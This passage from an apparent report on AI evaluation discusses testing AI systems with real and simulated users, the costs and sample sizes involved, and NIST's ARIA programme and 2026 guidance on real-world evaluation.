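To make the procedure cheaper, Mondal and Bhardwaj propose registering the plan before deployment, simulating users with language models, and using quick measures limited to cases that match a particular kind of user. They consider simulation the most vulnerable part, because a simulated user may share the blind spots of the system under test. They therefore recommend calibrating the simulations against data from real people and never approving a product on simulations alone. The Oxford study supports that caution, since its simulated patients did better than the real ones. Mondal and Bhardwaj don't show that the procedure works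 in practice. Their results for the coding assistant, including a 23% drop in junior engineers' unaided skill, are illustrations.

Evaluators choose the users, goals and abilities, so critics may also find the procedure too subjective. Mondal and Bhardwaj reply that benchmark designers make the same choices without stating them. Registration at least lets others see the choices and prevents evaluators from changing the goal after seeing the results.

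### Cost, delay and weak comparisons

Trials with users need many people to detect small differences. A trial needs about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 70% to 75%, but only about 90 in each group to detect a rise from 50% to 70%. NIST expected a full ARIA evaluation to involve hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers.

A small trial is still worth running because it can detect large failures. A few dozen participants would have been enough to reveal the gap the Oxford study found between models working alone and people using them. Mondal and Bhardwaj say evaluators should weigh the cost of testing against the harm it prevents, which gives a much stronger reason to test a hospital system than a chatbot for discussing sitcoms.

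Choosing tests and interpreting the results may be harder than recruiting people. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the 17 sets of participants who tested real applications in a Singapore pilot found both tasks hard, though they found the tests easy to run. Evaluators can reuse much of their work on choosing tests and interpreting results when the next model arrives.

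Developers also release new models faster than evaluators can publish results from these tests. NIST scheduled the ARIA pilot's testing for September and October 2024 and published its report in November 2025. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by keeping the tasks and questionnaires ready and repeating a small trial with each major release. Findings about people may stay valid longer than scores. For example, patients will probably keep leaving out symptoms whichever model they talk to, although a better model may ask about them.

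Conversations with real users are hard to compare, because one tester may ask about a simple comedy and another about a complicated thriller. Assigning testers to applications at random evens out much of this difference if the groups are large. ARIA's plan also concealed which application each tester was using, so a famous name couldn't influence their opinions.

Logged conversations, like those in the Sydney study, are an inexpensive source of realistic requests, but evaluators have to remove private details from them. They are also hard to replay with a new model, because the user's later messages respond to the old model's answers. Suppose a user asked for a biscuit recipe without nuts, got one with almonds and replied, "I said no nuts." If the new model's first recipe has no nuts, that reply no longer makes sense. Evaluators can reuse the opening messages, but they need a person or a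 simulated user to write the later ones. Logs also don't show what happened after the conversation, such as whether the user baked the biscuits or had an allergic reaction.

Developers can also monitor a system after release, which provides far more data than any trial. Mondal and Bhardwaj consider monitoring essential, but note that it detects harm only after people have suffered it. In healthcare, they add, monitoring may not show whether the model, the clinician's use of it or the local routine caused the harm. A developer could learn more by giving a new version to a random half of its users first and comparing their results with everyone else's.

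### ARIA and US guidance in 2026

NIST had planned a full ARIA evaluation for spring 2025, but in mid-2026 its resources page for the programme, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, still listed only material from the pilot. The programme has continued mainly by supporting evaluations run by others. In a March update, NIST (2026) described ARIA as providing resources that organisations can use to evaluate their own systems, and in September it published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations.

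In two 2026 drafts, NIST also favours evidence from real use. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-stage method for assessing a system's real-world impact and was open for comments until October 6. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) On November 24, NIST requested comments on the second draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). In July, NIST (2026) also announced a more conventional programme that runs models on hidden data, which guards against contamination but involves no users.

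This guidance encourages organisations to gather evidence from real use but does not require it. NIST offers the TEVV-Athlon method for use as needed, and the ARIA plan rules out using the programme for oversight or certification. A developer can therefore publish only benchmark scores without breaking any requirement in either.
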